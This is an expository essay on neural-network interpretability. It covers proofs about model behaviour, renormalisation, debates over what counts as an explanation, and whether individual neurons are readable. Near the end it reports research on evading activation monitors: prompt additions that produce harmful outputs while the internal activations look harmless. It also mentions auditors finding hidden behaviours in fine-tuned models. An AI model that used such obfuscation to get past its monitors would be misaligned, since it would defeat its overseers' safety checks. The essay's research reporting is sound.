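The idealised network treats all inputs symmetrically, so running it once gives the margin for all 14,400 pairs. The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds for trying every pair. It established an accuracy of nearly 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for most of the others. Many of the failures were networks that departed from the explanation, for example because they lacked some of the neurons it requires.

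Interventions had supported an earlier explanation of the same kind of network, but it gave a bound of 0% every time. Wu and colleagues repeated those interventions on a network for which the earlier explanation could not be right, and the results still supported it. A tight bound is therefore much stronger evidence than passing these interventions. A useless bound is only weak evidence against an explanation, because the proof may rely on overly pessimistic assumptions about details that the explanation left out.

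Researchers had to design each of these proofs by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines a way to automate them with a *crosscoder*, which describes the activations of many layers with a single list of features. The proof follows the error from layer to layer. If a layer can stretch differences by a factor of at most $K$, and the features describe that layer with an error of at most $\delta$, then a limit of $\varepsilon$ before the layer becomes

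$$K\varepsilon + \delta$$

after it. With $K = 2$, an initial error of 0.01 grows to about 10 after ten layers, even if $\delta$ is always zero.

The experiments used a 33-million-parameter language model that writes short stories. The limits were informative for single MLP layers but too large to prove anything about the whole model. Part of $\delta$ arises because several features affect the same neuron. Training the crosscoder to avoid this raised the strongest feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30% to 80%, but made the crosscoder's reconstructions about 20% less accurate. This training helps reduce $\delta$ but doesn't reduce the stretching.

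### Renormalisation

Physicists have a different way to justify leaving out details, by showing that the influence of those details fades at larger scales. *Renormalisation* is a family of methods for this. Each step coarse-grains the description, here by replacing several variables with one, and then *rescales* it by changing the units so that we can compare the new description with the old one.

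A long list of independent random numbers with variance 1 is a simple example. We coarse-grain by replacing each pair of numbers with its sum, and rescale by dividing by $\sqrt2$, which brings the variance back to 1. Each step multiplies the cumulant of order $r$ by

$$2^{\,1 - r/2}.$$

Each step therefore multiplies the mean by 1.41, leaves the variance unchanged, multiplies the third cumulant by 0.71, and halves the fourth. Physicists treat each quantity as a direction in which a description can vary. A direction is *relevant* if differences along it grow, *irrelevant* if they shrink, and *marginal* if they stay the same.

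If every number is +1 or −1 with equal chance, the fourth cumulant starts at −2. After ten steps, each new number combines 1,024 of the old ones and the fourth cumulant is about −0.002. The distribution is then nearly normal, as it would be for many other starting distributions. But a starting mean as small as 0.01 would grow to 0.32. Renormalisation thus shows which details we can drop and how quickly they stop mattering.

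Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, propose a research programme to do the same for neural networks. They distinguish two kinds of scheme:

- *Implicit* schemes describe the coarse-graining that a network itself carries out. For example, many image generators start from noise and settle the overall composition before the textures, so the amount of noise acts as a scale.
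- *Explicit* schemes are tools that researchers apply to a trained network. With a short list of features, one feature might stand for scientists in general. With a longer list, it might split into separate features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer.

A good explicit scheme should divide the network at the scales it uses. The goal is to prove *separation of scales*, meaning that once we know the coarse features, changing only the fine details cannot alter a chosen behaviour by more than a stated amount. Researchers could then rule out the possibility that a dangerous behaviour depends on details they ignored.

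This is still a goal. Greenspan and colleagues review existing theory, much of which applies to idealised cases such as infinitely wide networks. They call for a general tool for real networks and a toy model for studying separation of scales, but leave both to future work. The guarantee they think is reasonably achievable is also weaker than the title suggests, because it would be probabilistic, whereas over-approximation gives a strict limit.

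### Distance in a network

The order of the random numbers didn't matter because they were independent. When the parts of a system interact, physicists have to know which parts are close together. For example, a row of small magnets, each pointing up or down, might have a correlation of 0.9 between neighbours and $0.9^r$ between magnets $r$ places apart. If we keep every second magnet, the new neighbours have a correlation of 0.81. Repeating this gives 0.66, 0.43, 0.19 and 0.03, and at every step the correlation between neighbours is enough to describe the whole row.

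Now suppose the labels are mixed up, so we don't know which magnets are neighbours, and we keep a random half. Some of the remaining neighbours have a correlation of 0.9, others 0.81 or 0.73, so one number can no longer describe them all. Even with the labels in order, a poor choice of scheme can complicate the description. For example, if we simply drop some magnets from a two-dimensional grid, the exact description of the rest has distant magnets influencing each other directly.

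A layer of a neural network is like the row with mixed-up labels. We can swap two neurons, along with their weights, without changing any output, so we can't use a neuron's place in the list to work out what it is close to. Depth is not a reliable distance either, as we saw earlier. Greenspan and colleagues suggest several other candidates, including the distance between words in a text and how similarly the network treats two inputs. They expect the right scale, if there is a single one, to combine several of these, and they expect researchers will have to find it by experiment.

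I think bounding the effect of the omitted details is the programme's most serious problem. In physics, such a bound often comes from the fact that influences travel locally. Without a notion of distance that matches how influences spread through the network, we have nothing to derive a bound from.

Researchers who instead rank features by strength and treat the weak ones as irrelevant may leave out a feature that matters. In the earlier network with two activations, the weaker one determined the output. Greenspan and colleagues list a related failure, in which a quantity shrinks under coarse-graining but still affects large-scale behaviour. Physicists call such a quantity *dangerously irrelevant*.

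## When a coarse description counts as an explanation

A bank that uses a neural network to decide on loans may owe a rejected applicant a reason. It could offer a coarse description of the network, such as "it usually rejects people with high debts". This description might predict nearly every decision correctly without giving the reason for any of them.

### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

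A common way to explain a complicated model is to build a simpler one that imitates it. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that such explanations "must be wrong", because we wouldn't need the original if the simple model agreed with it in every case. If the simple model is wrong for one decision in ten, a person who receives its explanation can't tell whether their own decision is one of those.

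Rudin advises using a simple model from the start. Courts in the United States use COMPAS, a commercial system, to estimate whether someone will be arrested again after release. COMPAS uses more than 130 pieces of information about each person, but three rules about age and past crimes predict new arrests about as well. Rudin's advice is good when such rules exist, but nobody has found a short list of rules that can translate a letter or write a program.

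The argument also assumes that an explanation is meant to reproduce everything the original does. An abstraction is meant only to answer a specified list of queries. When we merged states A and B of a Markov chain into M, the smaller chain gave exact answers to every question about M and C, although it can't replace the original because it doesn't distinguish A from B. A useful simplification can therefore omit information without containing an error. Rudin's objection still applies to an explanation that has no list of queries, or that gives wrong answers to a tenth of the queries on its list.

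### A right answer for the wrong reason

Rudin also points out that two models can make nearly the same predictions while using completely different information. Most models that predict new arrests use age and criminal history but not race. Because race is correlated with both in the data, a simple model based on race could imitate many of their predictions.

Suppose a model flags everyone with three or more past arrests. In group A, 90 of 100 people have that many, and in group B, 10 of 100 do. The description "it flags group A and not group B" is right for 180 of the 200 people. If we then swap the group recorded in every file and leave the arrests alone, the model flags the same people as before. But the description now predicts the opposite decision for each person, so it is right for only 20.

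According to Rudin, the news organisation ProPublica made a mistake of this kind. It imitated COMPAS with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. COMPAS may instead depend on age and criminal history in a way a linear model can't capture.

The description based on groups is still useful because it correctly shows that the model flags one group far more often than the other, which matters to anyone judging whether the model is fair. Rudin suggests calling such results "summary statistics" or "trends" instead of explanations. That seems right, since the description covers the model's predictions for each group but not what would happen if someone's group were different.

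### Explaining with false models

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, replies that scientists regularly explain things with models they know to be false. The ideal gas law treats molecules as if they didn't interact, yet students who learn it understand gases better than before. Biologists' model of why vampire bats share blood with hungry neighbours assumes an infinite population and asexual reproduction. Both assumptions are false, but they remove complications that would hide the main point, that bats do better in the long run if they share with others that share.

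Fleisher's main example from AI is LIME, a method for explaining one decision at a time. LIME makes many altered copies of an input, such as a loan application with the salary slightly changed, and records the model's decision on each. It then fits a linear formula to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original input. The formula shows which features mattered most. In one case, LIME showed that an image classifier was telling wolves from huskies by the snow in the background.

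A LIME formula doesn't work like the original model and doesn't always agree with it. Fleisher argues that it can still explain a decision, for the same reasons as the gas law. The formula is simple enough to follow, it marks the features that make little difference, and it singles out the causes the applicant cares about. Fleisher admits that a worthless model can also be simple, so these benefits count only if the formula predicts well. Methods of this kind also often disagree about which features mattered most. Fleisher concedes that successful uses may be rare so far.

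The formula also depends on how far the altered copies are from the original. For example, when the input to the small absolute-value network is 0.1, a slight increase in the input raises the output by the same amount. A straight line fitted to inputs between 0.05 and 0.15 has a slope of 1, but one fitted to inputs spread evenly between −0.9 and 1.1 has a slope of about 0.15, which suggests that the input hardly matters. Each line is the best linear summary of its own range, so the explanation has to state the range.

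Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, accepts the comparison with science but objects that Fleisher shows only what these methods aim to do, not that they succeed. Some idealisations fail. For example, in 2021 the Dutch health institute built a model of nitrogen pollution that assumed nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. This saved computing time but attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and the assumption later had to be dropped.

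The gas law is different because physicists can add the missing interactions between molecules and check how much they matter. For carbon dioxide at room temperature, the correction is about 0.5% at atmospheric pressure and about 10% at 20 times that pressure. Ignoring the interactions therefore hardly affects the answers to most everyday questions about pressure. Leaving out the nitrogen from roads, however, directly changes the answer to how much pollution comes from roads.

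Sullivan suggests ways to test whether a simplified model succeeds. One test, *map*, requires the simplified model to give the same output as the original for every input. Sullivan cites a comparison in which the best method agreed with the original only about 85% of the time. Another test, *elimination*, removes the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant and checks whether the original model's decision stays the same. The description based on groups treats past arrests as irrelevant. If we erase them from the files, the model flags nobody, so 100 decisions change and the description fails. If everyone in group A and nobody in group B had three arrests, the description would match the model's decision on every existing file but would still fail this test.

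Fleisher similarly requires that if the bank tells an applicant that a low income was the reason for its decision, the low income must have caused that decision. A false assumption is harmless if it doesn't affect the answers to the queries, but "what caused this decision?" is also a query, and a formula that relies on a correlate of the cause gives the wrong answer to it.

### Matching the steps as well as the answers

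Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ask that an explanation predict a network's internal activations as well as its outputs. Suppose the activations at layer $i$ are $x_i$ and the explanation predicts $s_i$. The explanation is *explanatorily faithful* on a given set of inputs to the extent that $s_i$ is close to $x_i$ at every layer. *Behavioural faithfulness* requires only that the final outputs agree.

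By this definition, the square-root description of the small absolute-value network is only behaviourally faithful. For the input 4, it predicts an intermediate value of 16, but the network's activations are 8 and 0. The two-part description can match both activations.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also require a mechanistic explanation to trace the causes from input to output without gaps, be falsifiable, and refer to things that exist in the network. They distinguish this from an explanation that uses idealisations to help someone understand or predict. So a LIME formula could give an applicant some understanding, as Fleisher argues, without being a mechanistic explanation.

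Coarse descriptions rarely predict activations directly, so we have to decide what counts as a match. With the weights 5, −7, ⅕ and ⅐, the absolute-value network has activations 20 and 0 for the input 4. The two-part description is just as true of this network, but we have to rescale its predictions before they match the activations. This rescaling is a simple alignment map. Larger networks need more complicated maps, and Sutter and colleagues proved that an unrestricted map can make almost any algorithm match.

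We also have to decide how closely a description must match the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that any interpretation of a network depends on a chosen level of precision and a chosen way of measuring it. Someone who wants a guarantee about a safety-critical system needs more precision than someone who wants to steer a chatbot roughly. So even with explanatory faithfulness, we still have to choose queries, including ones about the intermediate steps.

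Correlated properties can cause trouble here too. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that activations *represent* a property if they carry information about it, if the network uses that information, and if swapping in activations from another input can make the network respond as though the property were present when it is absent, or the reverse. Suppose again that everyone in group A and nobody in group B has three arrests. An activation that records arrests could then appear to meet all three conditions for the person's group. We would need files that break this pattern, such as one for someone in group B with three arrests, to tell which of the two the activation records.

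### Single neurons or larger patterns

People who agree that an explanation should match a network's steps still disagree about how large those steps should be. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that explaining AI systems from their smallest parts upwards rests on a "flawed foundational assumption". They see AI models as complex systems that we should describe from the top down, and argue that years of work from the bottom up have produced little insight. Google DeepMind had just given lower priority to *sparse autoencoders*, which re-express a layer's activations as a short list of features.

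Anthropic's interpretability team has also changed its main aim, which used to be a full account of how a model's components produce its behaviour. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) wrote that the team now favours work that can help with safety soon, such as finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, along with research that describes models at different levels of abstraction. This is a judgement about what is useful now, and it doesn't show that a full account is impossible.

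One top-down method is *representation engineering*, which Zou, Hendrycks and others introduced in 2023. Researchers compare a model's activations on contrasting inputs, such as honest and dishonest statements, and find a direction that separates the two. They can then measure where the model's activations fall along that direction, or *steer* the model by adding the direction to them.

Successful steering doesn't prove that a direction has one meaning. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single direction that steers common language models towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly it is applied. If a direction stood for one concept, applying it more strongly should produce more of that concept. Hewitt also found two directions that each steer towards their own task but, added together, steer towards an unrelated one. Hewitt trained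 these directions to have unusual effects, so ordinary ones may be more predictable. But a label such as "honesty" is safe only for the strengths and combinations that someone has tested.

The case for starting with neurons has become much stronger. Researchers had largely given up on neurons because many respond to several unrelated things. In a 2023 study, an automated method could interpret only about 1.7% of the neurons in a language model. In October 2026, Cammarata estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that roughly 90% of the neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

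Cammarata thinks most apparent mixtures come from one idea growing. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The percentages depend on what counts as one job and how many weak activations are included, so Cammarata treats them as a rough guide.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers at Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what neurons add to a model's running total. They describe a neuron that is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John". Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of the sampled cases or fewer. A neuron that looks confusing when described by what activates it can therefore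 be simple to describe by what it contributes.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested the accuracy of short descriptions that AI agents wrote for neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Given only a description, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron or was random text. When neurons were strongly active, simulating them from their descriptions repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing them.

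This is good evidence that the descriptions contain real information, but it is less impressive for rare events. Suppose a neuron is strongly active in one passage in 1,000, and its description wrongly matches 5% of the others. The description will produce about 50 false matches for every correct match.

### From readable neurons to the whole network

Even if we can read every neuron, we may not be able to predict what thousands of them do together. Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 7.8% of activations in the parts of each layer that they studied, and the model's average prediction error rose by just 2.9%. That still leaves 320 neurons per layer for each token. In a model with 40 such layers, we would have to account for 12,800 neurons per token, as well as the interactions between them.

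inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same 2.9% increase in 23 open models. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Larger models are therefore sparser and also have more to explain.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as the features from sparse autoencoders, and used them to trace circuits. But in AlexNet, an older image classifier, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) found that larger patterns, the main directions of variation, gave more complete and easier-to-understand explanations than neurons did.

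Neurons are also only part of a transformer. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects the neurons to be fairly clean but thinks the running total between layers stores more features than it has dimensions, by letting the features overlap slightly. If so, even readable neurons would pass their results through a running total in which features can interfere with each other.

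The choice of text matters too. testingthewaters (2026) notes in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that one of the original reasons for studying mechanisms was to anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. A description that works on ordinary text may not cover those situations, just as the simplified bracket networks failed on unfamiliar structures.

A description of a network can be useful without being complete. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text. This generally worked better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as using trained methods, and neurons also helped auditors find hidden behaviours in models that had received extra training.

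Hendrycks and Hiscott's pessimism about small parts now looks overstated, at least for neurons. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi warn that low-level explanations can be hard or even impossible to turn into higher-level ones. Nobody has yet used either readable neurons or the top-down methods to predict how a whole language model will behave in a new kind of situation.

### The same behaviour from different internals

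Philosophers call a behaviour *multiply realisable* if different mechanisms can produce it. The absolute-value function is a simple example, because a network can compute it with infinitely many sets of weights. On a larger scale, trained GPT-2 and Pythia models use different circuits to work out which of two people received an object.

Coarse descriptions are useful partly because of multiple realisability, which means that many different mechanisms can make the same description true. "Computes the absolute value" stays true if we retrain the network and get different weights, whereas a description of particular neurons may not. But for the same reason, confirming a coarse description is only weak evidence about which mechanism the network uses.

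A single network can also switch between mechanisms when researchers intervene on it. McGrath and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, removed layers from a 7-billion-parameter version of the language model Chinchilla while it recalled facts. Removing a layer often lowered the right answer's score by much less than the layer had directly contributed to it, because later layers changed their own contributions and typically made up for about 70% of the loss.

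Suppose a layer adds 10 to the score of the right answer. When we remove it, later layers add 7 more than they did before, so the score falls by only 3. Someone who looked only at the final score would conclude that the layer contributes 3. Both numbers are correct, but 10 measures what the layer does in the intact network, while 3 measures how much the score drops without it.

Engineers sometimes encourage such backups with *dropout*, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Chinchilla was trained without dropout but still developed the ability to compensate. Shone and Dunlap also found redundancy at the level of neurons. Models recall facts through several paths, so researchers usually have to alter many neurons before a model answers wrongly. Most of these neurons represent ideas connected with the fact, so the paths are still readable.

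Redundancy can make a true claim about a mechanism look false. A path may be in use even if removing it leaves the answer unchanged, as in the earlier network that copied its input into two neurons. The more accurate description might then be "either path can supply the answer", even though it is coarser than a description of one path.

Attackers can exploit the same flexibility. Some safety systems monitor a model's activations for patterns that accompany harmful outputs. Bailey and colleagues (2024), in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, searched for prompt additions that would produce harmful outputs while the activations still looked harmless. The attacks worked more than 90% of the time, and the monitors caught almost none of them. After retraining a monitor on the successful attacks, they could still find new ones, and they repeated this cycle more than 70 times.

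Bailey and colleagues searched for these activations, so their results don't show that models often produce them in ordinary use. But a monitor's summary can be accurate on every harmful output in its training data and still describe only some of the ways the model can produce one.
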